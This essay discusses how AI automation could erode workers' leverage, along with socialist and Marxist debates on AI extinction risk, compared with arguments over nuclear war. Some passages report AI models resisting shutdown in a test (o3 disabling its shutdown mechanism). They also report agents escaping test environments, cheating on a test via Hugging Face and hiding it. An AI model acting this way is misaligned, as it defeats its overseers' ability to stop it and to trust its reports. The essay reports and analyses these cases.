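Suppose a firm produces goods worth 1,000 a day and a strike stops 90% of its output, costing it 900 a day. If AI later keeps 90% of production running, the same strike costs the firm 100 a day.

Suppose the strikers want a pay rise that would cost the firm 20 a day, or 5,000 over a year of 250 working days, and can afford to stay out for ten days. Before automation, a ten-day strike would cost the firm 9,000, so it would be cheaper to pay. Afterwards the strike would cost 1,000, so the firm could wait for it to end. The union might have as many members and as much money as before, which would leave its associational power intact, but it would have lost most of its structural power.

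The share of tasks that AI performs can be a poor guide to how much power workers have lost. If AI did 95% of the work at a port but only human engineers could restart a jammed crane, a strike by the engineers would soon stop the whole port. Workers could therefore keep much of their power through years of automation, then lose it quickly when machines took over the last tasks essential to production.

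The American screenwriters' strike of 2023 shows what workers can win while they still have leverage. Dollars & Sense's *AI and the Future of Work* (2023) reports that 11,500 writers stayed out for nearly five months. Their contract makes studios disclose AI-generated material and stops them forcing writers to use AI. The writers had leverage because the studios still needed them to write scripts. If AI could write scripts that audiences liked just as much, another strike would mostly cost the writers their pay.

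### Why redundancy differs from a reserve army

Marx expected machines to put people out of work, but he thought capital would still need the unemployed. In the chapter of *Capital* that Bibliomania reproduces, he calls them an "industrial reserve army" and "a condition of existence of the capitalist mode of production". He argues that industry expands in sudden bursts, and population growth alone can't supply the extra workers fast enough. Employers therefore hire from the unemployed in booms and lay workers off in slumps. The unemployed also keep wages down, because workers who ask for more know that someone without a job would take theirs.

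A mill owner who expects a boom has some reason to want the unemployed alive, fit for work and living nearby, and the unemployed can expect to regain some bargaining power when it comes. Neither holds when workers are permanently redundant. If machines can fill every new job, employers won't rehire anyone in a boom, and if hardly anyone earns a wage, they don't need the unemployed to keep wages low. Marx called paupers the "dead weight" of the reserve army, but he meant the bottom layer of the working class, not most of it.

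Capitalists might also keep people in work because, as Robert Ovetz argues in Dollars & Sense, work is a means of social control and mass unemployment risks disorder. Capitalists as a group may have this reason to preserve jobs, but competition would still push each firm to automate. Ovetz also cites the French socialist André Gorz, who feared that automation would leave a small elite of employed workers, a superfluous majority, and a ruling class that stayed dominant even after the capitalist economy had stopped functioning.

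### Frase's four futures

In Jacobin's *Four Futures* (2011) and a later book, the American socialist writer Peter Frase asked what might follow if machines did nearly all the work. In his thought experiment, which he did not intend as a forecast, the outcome depends on whether ecological damage leaves resources scarce and whether a small class still owns nearly everything.

| Future | Resources | Society | How people live |
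|---|---|---|---|
| Communism | Abundant | Equal | They take what they need and do the work that interests them |
| Rentism | Abundant | Hierarchical | They pay the owners of patents and copyrights for goods that machines could copy almost free |
| Socialism | Scarce | Equal | Machines produce, and people decide together how much each may consume |
| Exterminism | Scarce | Hierarchical | The rich keep what there is and leave everyone else to die, or kill them |

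One problem with rentism is that people without wages would struggle to pay the rent. Exterminism follows more directly from the leverage argument. Frase tells Karlin in *Futures Shaped by Automation and Catastrophe* that bosses and workers have always fought over the product while depending on each other. Robots end the bosses' dependence on workers. If giving everyone a decent life would then lower the living standards of the rich, the rich might retreat behind drones and surveillance and leave the poor to die from war, disease and climate disasters. A review in New Proposals quotes his remark that the poor would become "merely a danger and an inconvenience". Commonweal judges this worse than the world of *The Hunger Games*, where the rulers still need their subjects' labour.

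Frase doesn't claim that exterminism is likely, and there are reasons to doubt it. Having no use for people isn't a motive for killing them, and many countries support severely disabled people whom no employer wants to hire. His scenario also depends on scarcity, since owners with plenty could easily support everyone. But AI could create scarcity without ecological collapse if its owners wanted ever more land and electricity for data centres.

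### Losing power without a ruling class

Frase assumes that the machines do what their owners want. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that the owners could lose power too, even if no AI plotted against them.

On their account, economies and states serve people fairly well partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but more because these institutions have always needed human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. They cite the historian Charles Tilly, who traced the growth of more inclusive states to this dependence. As AI improves, firms and governments that keep humans in charge are outcompeted by those that don't. Companies use their growing wealth to influence law and public opinion, making the process harder to reverse. People might stay comfortable while deciding less and less, or AI-run businesses might outbid them for land and energy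 until people could no longer afford to live.

Competition drives this process, as it did in Marx's example of the potteries. A chief executive who insists on understanding every decision may lose customers to one who lets an AI decide. Marxists usually expect such a process to leave some class in power. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, capitalists who replace their workers are also helping to bring about their own removal, though each may profit for years.

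In a simplified model inspired by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise for a time as AI spreads and then collapse shortly before automation is complete. Good wages could therefore reassure workers just before they lose their leverage. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume AI will keep progressing while people lose power, even though mass unrest or a financial crash could interrupt that progress.

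### Oil states and the intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine expect a small number of humans to stay in charge for at least a while. In The Intelligence Curse (2025), they compare AGI to oil. A government that lives on taxes from its citizens' work has a reason to build schools and roads, because educated citizens earn more and pay more tax. A government that lives on oil revenue has less reason to, and one that lived on taxes from a few AI companies would be in much the same position. Human teachers might still be better than machines, but nobody powerful would gain by paying for schools.

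The evidence from resource-rich states is mixed. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that autocrats spend on welfare when they fear revolt, and Oman's rulers had fought a Marxist-led rebellion in the south until the mid-1970s. Omanis thus gained from the threat of revolt, which had little to do with their labour. Drago and Laine doubt that this threat would work against a state with AI surveillance and cheap armed drones.

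Norway did better still, with a fund now worth more than $300,000 for each citizen. It was already a stable democracy with little corruption when it found oil. A 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, which Drago and Laine also cite, found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, another of Drago and Laine's examples, is less informative because most of its $24 trillion of minerals are still in the ground and decades of war would have impoverished it anyway.

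The experience of oil states suggests that institutions can outlast a government's need for its people's work if they are established before that need ends. But these states still employ people in their ministries, hospitals and armies, so Replacement AI would put institutions under greater strain.

### Would people still have paid work?

Laine had set out part of the argument earlier in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*. In *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless*, the economist Maxwell Tabarrok (2025) replied that people would still have work because of comparative advantage. Suppose that in an hour an AI can write 20 reports or sort 4 boxes of parts, while a person can write 1 report or sort 1 box. The AI is better at both. But each box the AI sorts means 5 fewer reports, whereas each box the person sorts means only 1 fewer. If AI time is limited, the AI should write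 and the person should sort.

In the example, the person stops benefiting once AI time is cheap. If a company can rent another AI for 40 cents an hour and have a box sorted for 10 cents, a person who sorts one box an hour can earn no more than 10 cents an hour. Comparative advantage determines which job a person is best off doing, but it doesn't ensure that the job pays enough to live on. Readers of Tabarrok's article made this point and asked why there are now so few horses if trade protects every worker.

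Matthew Barnett of the research group Epoch AI argued in January 2025 that AGI could push wages below subsistence. A simple production function shows how. Output is *A* × *T*^0.1 × *K*^0.3 × *L*^0.6, where *A* is technology, *T* is land and other fixed resources, *K* is equipment and *L* counts human and AI workers together. The wage is what one more worker adds to output. If AI multiplies *L* by 100 and nothing else changes, the wage falls by 84%. If companies also build 100 times as much equipment, it falls by 37%, because land is still limited. Technology would have to improve by about 58% to cancel the 37% fall, which isn't implausible in an economy full of AGIs. The pessimistic result therefore depends on AI replacing people at every task, AI workers multiplying faster than some other input, and technology improving too slowly to make up for it.

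Tabarrok notes that workers have received 50 to 60% of national income for at least 200 years, despite constant automation. This is a good reason to doubt that wages will collapse soon. But earlier machines left people with other tasks to move to, and employers could not add the equivalent of a thousand workers by buying computer chips, as they could with AGI.

People could also keep well-paid jobs but lose their leverage. *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* accepts that customers may go on paying for human therapists, personal chefs and fitness instructors. But if every podcaster in the world went on strike, to use the essay's example, the economy would carry on. If machines could keep a ward safe and patients merely preferred human nurses, nurses would have less power than they have now, though still more than podcasters.

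### Choke points, votes and soldiers

People have predicted the end of workers' power before. Silver recalls that observers in the early twentieth century thought the assembly line would destroy the unions, because it made craft skills obsolete and divided the workforce. But workers then discovered how easily they could stop the line. In New Politics' *In Search of Worker Strategy*, the historian John Womack says that whenever a company changes its production process, workers get a chance to learn the new system and find its weak points.

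AI has weak points. Data centres need technicians, electricity and replacement parts, and most of the world's advanced chips come from factories in Taiwan. A few hundred people might be able to interrupt AI services in thousands of firms, which would give them more workplace power than car workers ever had. But companies could pay such a small group very well and spread their computing over enough sites that no local strike could stop it. Workers whose jobs were safe might not want to strike for everyone else. Their power would also end once robots could do the maintenance.

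People can vote whether or not they have a job. Pensioners do little of the work in rich countries, yet politicians are afraid to cut their pensions. This counts against the leverage argument, though pensioners live in societies that still need most other adults to work. *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* suggests that office workers in France similarly benefit from the leverage of lorry drivers and dockers, who could paralyse the country on everyone's behalf. The essay admits that this idea is hard to test, because it predicts no loss of democracy until machines have replaced the last essential workers.

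Votes depend on people to enforce the result, and an autocrat depends on police and soldiers, who sometimes refuse to shoot. Kulveit and colleagues point out that automated forces would remove this check, and could do so before AI had replaced most civilian workers. Keeping humans in armies and police forces may therefore protect people's leverage more than saving any particular industry would.

### Workers' movements as a route to limits on AI

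In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred think labour movements may offer the most effective route to a ban on advanced AI. They start from an earlier proposal by the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne to use AI accidents to win support for a ban. An accident would have to be frightening enough to move the public but not so bad that a ban came too late, and such an accident might never happen. Widespread job losses seem more likely, and companies would find them harder to dismiss as a technical fault. Unions also have more members than AI safety groups and more experience of organising across borders. If unions won a ban to save jobs, it would also reduce the risk of extinction.

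Sterri and Skjelbred think the job losses would have to come quickly. If they came slowly, governments could placate people with small concessions, and workers might blame themselves for failing to retrain. They conclude that people who want a ban might have reason, in the short run, to support faster automation and oppose measures that soften it, including a basic income. They admit that this strategy is "ethically dubious" and could bring authoritarian governments to power, or leave skilled and angry people with time to misuse AI. The strategy would also be hard to keep secret, and a union that learned of it would be unlikely to trust the ban's supporters again.

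They write that "the moment must be seized" once automation has gone far enough, but they don't discuss what automation does to strikes. The leverage argument makes their timing harder. Before AI takes many jobs, workers can stop production but may see no reason to. Afterwards they will be angry, but stopping work will cost employers little. Speeding up automation shortens the period in which workers are both alarmed and powerful. The strategy could still work later through protests and votes, but it would then rest on associational power alone.

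AI could also become dangerous before it takes many jobs. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that laboratories have to sell products to keep their investors, so automation should come first. That is plausible but uncertain, since a company might keep its most capable models for its own research. In that case, unions would need to demand limits on training as well as use. The screenwriters' contract controls what studios do with AI but does not stop laboratories from building far more capable systems.

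### Whether basic income replaces power

Williams and Srnicek hoped that a basic income would strengthen workers by letting them refuse bad jobs. Silver counts non-wage income as a source of marketplace bargaining power, which supports their view. But refusing a job puts pressure on an employer only if the employer needs someone to do it. A basic income that helps a cleaner bargain today would give her no bargaining power if nobody wanted to hire her.

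Government payments would still keep people who lose their work fed, which matters a great deal. Kulveit and colleagues warn, however, that these people would then depend on the government, whereas a government that taxes workers depends on them. Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2016 the governor, facing a large deficit, cut the dividend by about half, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. Voters later elected a governor who promised to restore it, but most dividends since then have been smaller than the old formula would have given.

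The Alaskans had votes, courts and jobs, and they still lost part of the money. People without jobs would need stronger protection, such as a constitutional right to the payment, or voting shares in AI companies that no government could easily take back. Workers are best placed to demand these protections while employers still need their labour, which is also when a basic income looks least necessary.

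## Socialists divided over the risk of human extinction

Socialists disagree about what workers should demand if they bargain over AI while employers still need them. Some would give high priority to halting systems that could kill everyone. Others think this danger is a fantasy, a distraction from what AI already does, or a way of selling AI.

### What the socialist case borrows and what it adds

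Garrison Lovely complained in his *Jacobin* cover story *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) that the left had been "conspicuously quiet" about the possibility that advanced AI could kill everyone.

| Premise | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Companies may soon build AI that matches people at almost any intellectual task | AI researchers |
| Millions of copies of such an AI could do AI research, so progress might speed up enormously | AI researchers |
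| Nobody knows how to make it reliably pursue the goals its makers intended | AI researchers |
| If it had other goals, it might treat people as an obstacle and be able to remove them | AI researchers |
| Firms that compete for profit will build it anyway and cut corners on safety | Socialist accounts of competition, supported by people in the industry |
| Once it is valuable enough, its owners will not let anyone unplug it | Lovely's view of how capital protects its assets |

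The technical premises come mainly from people such as Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who pioneered the methods behind today's AI, and Marx's work does not help in judging those premises. Lovely cites a 2022 survey in which nearly half of the machine-learning researchers who responded put the chance of extinction, or of similarly permanent disempowerment, at 10% or more. Only about 17% of those invited responded, and expert guesses about something that has never happened are weak evidence. Still, the responses make it hard to believe that only marketing departments worry about extinction.

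Lovely's best example of the power of profit is what happened at OpenAI in November 2023. The company's nonprofit board, which had a duty to humanity rather than to investors, dismissed Sam Altman. Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, offered jobs to the whole staff, and most of them threatened to accept. Altman was back in less than a week. Later reporting attributed the dismissal to the board's general mistrust of Altman, so investors did not overrule a specific safety decision. But the board's duty to humanity gave it little power once investors and staff opposed it.

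The pursuit of profit makes human extinction more likely only if AI could plausibly escape human control. Otherwise, companies that neglect safety will cause ordinary scandals and accidents. If AI can escape control, competition between companies makes a disaster more likely, though even a careful public laboratory might fail to prevent one.

The Workers Power review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book borrows its technical case in the same way and adds the historical claim that capitalists develop any technology once the science exists and there is money in it. As evidence that AI might resist being switched off, the reviewer cites a test in which OpenAI's o3 model disabled its shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials. When the testers explicitly told o3 to allow the shutdown, it still disabled the mechanism in 7 of 100. Even 7 is too many for a machine that people must be able to stop, but the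 drop suggests that the model was mostly trying to finish its task.

Yudkowsky and Soares want a coalition that campaigns on extinction alone, to keep it as broad as possible. The reviewer would rather build a movement through strikes over surveillance and job losses, and proposes that unions join AI safety campaigners in a workers' inquiry. This is a distinctly socialist contribution because it gives a reason to act on a danger that seems remote to people who already have a grievance and still have some structural power.

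### The events of September 2026

By early September several AI developers had disclosed that agents had got out of closed test environments. In the best-known case, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), more than a thousand OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face to find answers to a test, and tried to hide what they were doing. Leigh Phillips recounts in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026) that Anthropic and Meta then admitted their models had reached outside networks during testing. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, objects that the word "rogue" treats software as a person. That is a fair criticism of the headlines, but the agents had still done something their operators had told them not to do.

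On 9 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that "This is not a marketing stunt." Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher who stayed at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within ten years at more than 10%.

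Coxon's later interviews were more cautious than the headlines. *Is AI going to kill us all?* (Wittekindt, 2026) quotes Coxon as saying that current models pose no risk of extinction and that the frightening prospect is AI that makes itself more intelligent. Wittekindt complains that Coxon revealed nothing from inside Anthropic and proposed no concrete measures. The resignation is therefore good evidence of what some insiders believe but adds little evidence that they are right.

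On 3 September, Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence, which they unveiled on 23 September. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had rules in place. The agency would monitor leading systems, have developers remove dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown commands, and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means the state dissolves them. The bill would commit the United States to seeking international agreements.

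The bill defines superintelligence much more broadly than usual. Its definition covers any system that can match human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so, as well as any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. This includes AGI, so the bill would permanently ban the technology that luxury communists hope will bring abundance, as well as the more powerful one that Coxon fears.

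Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, but Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, said it was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Congress had not passed it by early December. If it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both houses, but President Trump, who has resisted calls for more oversight of AI, could veto it.

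### Whether AI can improve itself

Sebastian Wittekindt, writing for the Trotskyist organisation Revolutionary Communist International, rejects the premise on which Coxon's fear depends. He calls recursive self-improvement, in which each AI builds a better one, an "impossibility" with today's technology. He argues that models have improved because companies trained them with exponentially more data and computing power, and that their abilities come from humanity's accumulated knowledge, which companies took without paying. If so, an AI left to itself might soon have nothing more to learn.

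*On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models* (2026) gives this argument some mathematical support. If a model trains on its own output with no new outside information, each round can copy the mistakes of the last and lose more of the rare cases, until the model degenerates. But the paper also concludes that the result does not apply to systems that check themselves against something external. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess in 2017 by playing against itself, without studying human games, because the rules determined who had won. AI research also has outside checks, since an agent can change a training method, train a small model with it and measure whether the model improved.

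AI already does part of the work of building AI. According to Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Anthropic said in May that its model Claude had written 80% of the code the company merged into its software. Anthropic has an interest in reporting a high figure, and building AI also requires deciding which experiments are worth running and inventing new methods. Wittekindt is right that the full loop of recursive self-improvement does not exist yet, but "impossible" is far too strong for a process that is partly under way.

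He also argues that bottlenecks cap the pace of progress. Suppose the next generation of AI takes 12 months to build, each generation doubles the speed of research, and each needs three times as much research as the one before. Later generations would take 18 months, then 27, so progress would slow down even though AI was improving itself. If each generation needed only one and a half times as much research, later ones would take 9 months, then 6.75, and all of them would arrive within four years. Shortages of chips or electricity would interfere long before that. Still, Wittekindt needs evidence that research is getting harder faster than AI is speeding it up.

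The best available estimate comes from METR, a group that evaluates AI models. In a report commissioned by Anthropic, METR judged that the company's models had improved in one year by about as much as they would have in two years at the earlier pace. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI, with substantial uncertainty. Salvaggio points out that Anthropic redacted the evidence METR had found most useful, shortly before a share sale that aimed to value the company at $1.4 trillion. Even if the estimate is correct, a doubling in speed is compatible with either version of the arithmetic.

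El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, found no sustained AI self-improvement in the record from 2023 to 2025, sixty years after the mathematician I. J. Good proposed the idea. That record is less reassuring now that companies are trying to make such self-improvement happen. Piper (2026) explains in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* that OpenAI and Anthropic intend to have AI do most of the work of developing AI, while people read its reports. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* sensibly concludes that the most extreme intelligence explosions are very unlikely, but that a rapid jump large enough to affect safety is credible.

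### Goals, understanding and a way to kill everyone

Richard Seymour, a British socialist writer, makes a different technical objection in *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026). He argues that a language model is a fixed mathematical function with no more goals of its own than a thermostat. In his view, researchers may find it useful to describe a model's behaviour as if it had goals, but then slip into treating these goals as real causes that could generate further goals, such as staying switched on.

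Some popular accounts do make this slip, but avoiding it doesn't remove the danger. A badly wired thermostat can overheat a house without having any desires. Something in the trained model and the software that runs it causes the regular behaviour that people call a goal, and it does so whatever they call it. Agents also work in repeated steps and can keep notes, so a system can pursue a task for days even if its model doesn't change. Seymour's argument is stronger if he means that nobody has shown how a habit such as cheating on tests would grow into a lasting plan to overthrow humanity. The Hugging Face agents broke rules to finish an assignment, which is very different from wanting power for its own sake.

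Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist, argue in *The AI Con* (2025) that AI is elaborate autocomplete. In a passage that Transformer quotes, they explain the excitement about it by calling AI "a bill of goods you are being sold to line someone's pockets". Bender holds that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning even in principle. This may be correct as philosophy, but no improvement in performance could count against it, so it doesn't help predict what the systems will be able to do.

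Nathan Robinson, who publishes the left-wing magazine *Current Affairs*, asked on X how AI would kill "literally everyone on earth", and whether a robot was supposed to make a virus in a secret laboratory. People who fear extinction usually point to an engineered disease, a nuclear war that AI tricks people into starting, or attacks on food and power supplies. Each would face serious obstacles. A disease rarely kills everyone it infects or reaches every remote island, and the AI would need people or robots to run its power stations afterwards.

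Some people who worry about extinction reply that a chess novice can be sure of losing to a grandmaster without being able to predict the moves. The comparison works only if the AI is that superior and if intelligence gives as much of an advantage in the real world as it does in chess. It explains why nobody can supply a detailed mechanism, but it also makes the prediction hard to test. Robinson's question is a weaker objection to the broader idea of catastrophic AI risk, because humanity could permanently lose control, or billions of people could die, without everyone dying.

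*If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist*, an article in Robinson's magazine, Current Affairs, leaves open whether AI will cause human extinction. It argues that AI clearly threatens many kinds of catastrophic harm either way, and that ruthless private companies should not have such power over the future. The article doesn't retract Robinson's doubt about the mechanism, but someone who shares that doubt could still want to stop the companies.

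### Harm now and harm later

In Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026), Branko Marcetic calls the debate about superintelligence largely beside the point because AI is already doing immense damage, though he does not deny that superintelligence might be dangerous. He cites a CNN report that a chatbot falsely claimed that a Chinese ship was carrying nuclear cargo, and that American military planes took off to support a raid on the ship before officials noticed the mistake. He also blames civilian deaths in Iran and Gaza on the American and Israeli armed forces' reliance on AI, and describes students who hand their thinking over to chatbots. The danger in his examples comes from people trusting a machine that makes mistakes rather than from AI being cleverer than they are.

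Marcetic recognises that a war between the United States and China could kill hundreds of millions of people, so his most alarming example is a catastrophic AI risk. An essay published by Historical Materialism expresses a similar fear that AI will help to kill or gravely injure millions of people, above all in war, but dismisses the idea of a superior machine as "silly". These writers disagree with Lovely more about how AI might cause mass death than about whether it might.

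Campaigns against different kinds of harm don't have to compete, though one can take time and attention from another. Common Dreams reports that at a symposium in April, Sanders discussed lost jobs, loneliness among young people and surveillance before naming loss of control as the greatest danger. Lovely's 2026 book *Obsolete* gives a reason for combining these concerns. Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026) explains that Lovely, who calls himself a "reformer", traces both present harms and possible catastrophes to competition, concentrated power and a lack of accountability.

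Problems with a common cause may still need different remedies. A ban on superintelligence would not have stopped the analyst from trusting a chatbot about the ship, nor would requiring humans to check military intelligence stop a laboratory from losing control of its model. Independent inspection and approval before release might help with both.

Where socialists do have to choose between addressing present harms and preventing extinction, the present harms are more certain, but extinction would be far worse in scale. Even a 0.1% chance of killing everyone alive amounts to about 8 million expected deaths. People can use this kind of arithmetic to justify almost anything if they invent the probabilities, so Marcetic's side has good reason to distrust it. But that side cannot dismiss the risk merely because it lies in the future, and socialists don't usually dismiss future climate harms for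 that reason.

### Criti-hype

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that exaggerates a technology's power and so helps the people who sell it. By this argument, warnings that a machine could be powerful enough to kill everyone make it sound worth an enormous investment. OpenAI had already attracted a great deal of publicity in February 2019, when it withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2, citing fears of misuse. It released the model nine months later without any disaster.

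Seymour first wrote on X that AI risk was "100 percent bullshit" and a public relations game. In his Jacobin article a week later, he accepted that Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say, but argued that fear of AI helps the industry because people who consider themselves responsible can use it to justify building AI before somebody worse does. This second argument is much more convincing because it explains how a sincere belief in danger can speed up the race to build AI, as happened when fear of DeepMind helped inspire the founding of OpenAI.

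The strong version of the claim, that the industry invented the danger of extinction to increase sales, fits the facts poorly. Lovely notes that nearly 700 people signed the 2023 statement on extinction, most of them academics, and that none worked for Amazon, Apple or IBM. The heads of the leading AI laboratories did sign. But Altman became more optimistic in public about avoiding extinction as OpenAI approached profitability, and one would expect the opposite if warnings of extinction helped sales. The AI researcher Inioluwa Deborah Raji suggested to Lovely that an industry that wanted criticism to be harmless might prefer it to concern the distant future. That may be so, but it does not show that the industry invented the danger.

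Axios's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) also counts against the publicity theory. It reports that many employees of the two companies no longer think their strongest internal models can be released safely, and that some want training to stop. Employees who own shares might gain from a rumour that their models are extremely powerful, but they would probably lose money if training stopped. The employees who endorsed the Sanders and Casar bill went further and publicly backed prison sentences for anyone who continued the work. The report is evidence that employees are afraid, but they could be sincere and still be mistaken about the models.

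Outside critics have attacked the companies as well. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) the day before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading. A sceptic could say that even this criticism advertised how advanced Anthropic's AI was. But if praise, criticism and silence all count as marketing, no observation could disprove the theory.

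Distrust of AI companies is also a reason to ignore their warnings, but not by itself a reason to think the risk is lower. Suppose a socialist thinks there is a 5% chance of catastrophe and believes that AI companies would warn of one whether or not the danger was real. Their warnings then carry no information, so the estimate should stay at 5%. The warnings would be a reason to lower it only if companies were more likely to give them when there was no danger. A sceptic who wants to dismiss the risk entirely needs an argument about AI itself.

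The claims that self-improvement has limits, that models lack goals of the relevant kind and that nobody has a plausible mechanism for extinction concern the technology. Researchers can test some of them, and they would matter just as much if AI companies did not seek profit. Other claims are about people's interests, such as that executives want investment or that safety campaigners depend on rich donors. Lovely discloses that he once received a grant from a fund connected to effective altruism, the philanthropic movement that pays for much AI safety work. Readers may want to check his sources more carefully for that reason, but the grant has no effect on what an AI could do. Marxists have good reason to accept this, since Friedrich Engels's profits from a Manchester cotton firm helped to support Marx while he wrote *Capital*.

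Phillips answers the charge with the fable of the boy who cried wolf. He grants that Silicon Valley oversold cryptocurrency and the metaverse, and that earlier predictions of doom, from overpopulation to black holes in a particle accelerator, came to nothing. But in the fable a wolf does eventually come, and the false alarms have made people slow to respond, so he argues that the left should examine each new piece of evidence. The millennium bug, another of his examples, supports his argument more than he intends, because programmers had spent years fixing it.

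He also points to people who warn of AI without selling it, including Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, and Britain's AI Security Institute. Bailey's warning concerned the systems banks depend on, which is serious but far short of extinction. Phillips says that one can doubt extinction and still conclude that the dangers are far greater than the sceptics admit. The evidence of 2026 supports that conclusion well, but it supports Hubinger's figure of more than 10% much less well, because there is no experiment or historical record from which to calculate it.

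Even if the sceptics are right that AI is overhyped, exposing the hype is not enough. *Deflating "Hype" Won't Save Us* argues that calling something hype is a technical claim about what it can do, whereas the left's real objection is to the political projects AI serves. The same reasoning applies to people who accept the risk, because proving AI is dangerous doesn't determine who should control it or who should pay for a pause.

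A source's interests matter when it alone holds the evidence. Anthropic withheld some of METR's evidence from the public, and the figure for how much of Anthropic's code Claude writes comes from the company itself. Workers Power calls on socialists to "open the books" of the technology companies, an old demand of the workers' movement that originally concerned profits and wages. Extending this demand to test results and training records would let outsiders check the claims of both the companies and their critics.

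## Class interest and human survival in Marxist debates on nuclear weapons

Even if AI companies opened their books and the records persuaded socialists that AI might kill everyone, they would still have trouble fitting this danger into Marxist theory. Marxists usually explain what firms and governments do by asking which class benefits, and they expect the class that suffers to stop it. Extinction would benefit no class and destroy them all. Marxists argued for decades about the same difficulty in the case of nuclear war.

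### Common ruin

On the first page of the *Communist Manifesto*, Marx and Engels write that past class struggles ended either in the rebuilding of society or "in the common ruin of the contending classes" (Project Gutenberg edition). They give no example, though readers often think of the fall of Rome. At the end of the same chapter, they call the victory of the working class inevitable, which is hard to reconcile with the possibility of common ruin. The Polish-German revolutionary Rosa Luxemburg took that possibility more seriously in 1915, when she wrote that the First World War had left society a choice between socialism and barbarism.

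Even so, a ruined society usually has survivors. After Rome fell, people went on farming and new classes formed among them. Marx and Engels did not consider a disaster that left nobody alive, which would end class struggle without anyone winning it.

### Moscow and Beijing on nuclear war

In November 1957, China's leader, Mao Zedong, spoke in Moscow to leaders of communist parties from around the world. In *Excerpt from the Unedited Translation of Mao Zedong’s Speech*, Mao (1957) guessed that a nuclear war might kill a third of the world's 2.7 billion people, then said this was probably too low. He recalled telling Jawaharlal Nehru, India's prime minister, that if half of humanity died, "the other half will still remain, but imperialism will be destroyed completely". Mao predicted that the whole world would then be socialist and that the population would recover within a century.

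In the same speech, Mao asked for fifteen years of peace, called the likely deaths "very scary" and assumed that the other side would attack first, though people often quote these remarks as if he wanted a war. His reasoning is still poor. The world's population doubled in the four decades after he spoke, so recovery within a century was not an absurd estimate, but that growth was helped by harvests, hospitals and trade that a nuclear war would have wrecked. He also gave no reason why the survivors would be socialists. And his argument depends on there being survivors, so if a war would kill everyone, it offers no comfort even to someone who cares only about defeating imperialism.

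The Chinese party defended a similar view in "Long Live Leninism!", an article of April 1960 that the Marxists Internet Archive's *Sino-Soviet Split Document Archive* reproduces in English. Its main target was the Yugoslav leader Josip Broz Tito, who had said that Marx and Lenin did not predict atomic bombs. The article replied that people, not weapons, decide history. If imperialists started a nuclear war, they would destroy themselves, and the result would "certainly not" be "the so-called annihilation of mankind". The victorious people would quickly build a civilisation "thousands of times higher than the capitalist system" on the debris of imperialism. The article's evidence was that China had outlasted Japan's better-equipped army and had fought the Americans in Korea. But a beaten army could retreat and recruit again in those wars, so they are little guide to a war that could destroy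 dozens of cities in an afternoon.

The Soviet party replied in an open letter on 14 July 1963 that "the atomic bomb does not draw class distinctions" (Marxists Internet Archive translation). It argued that because the bomb strikes whole areas, it would kill millions of workers for every monopolist, and asked who would build the beautiful future if exploiters and exploited lay under the same ruins.

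They were less fair to the Chinese text. They treated the passage as a proposal to start a war, when the Chinese writers were describing what would follow if imperialists started one. The same article called for a ban on nuclear weapons. The quotation has "ruins" where the Chinese party's English version has "debris", but this is only a difference of translation.

The Soviet leaders did not think they had given up class analysis. They reasoned that workers cannot make a revolution if they are dead, so preventing nuclear war serves the working class, and "in that sense it is a class struggle". This argument explains well why workers should care about survival, without claiming that survival matters only to them, but it doesn't explain why capitalists, who would die too, might bring about the war.

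The letter also appeals to consent through imagined workers in capitalist countries, who ask the Chinese what right they have to decide "questions involving our very existence". The question is fair, but the Soviet government had put missiles in Cuba the year before without asking those workers either, and the letter admits that the crisis brought a real danger of nuclear war. Each party's theory also suited its weapons policy. The Soviet Union had many bombs and was about to sign a treaty banning most nuclear tests. China had none, rejected the treaty, and tested its first bomb in October 1964.

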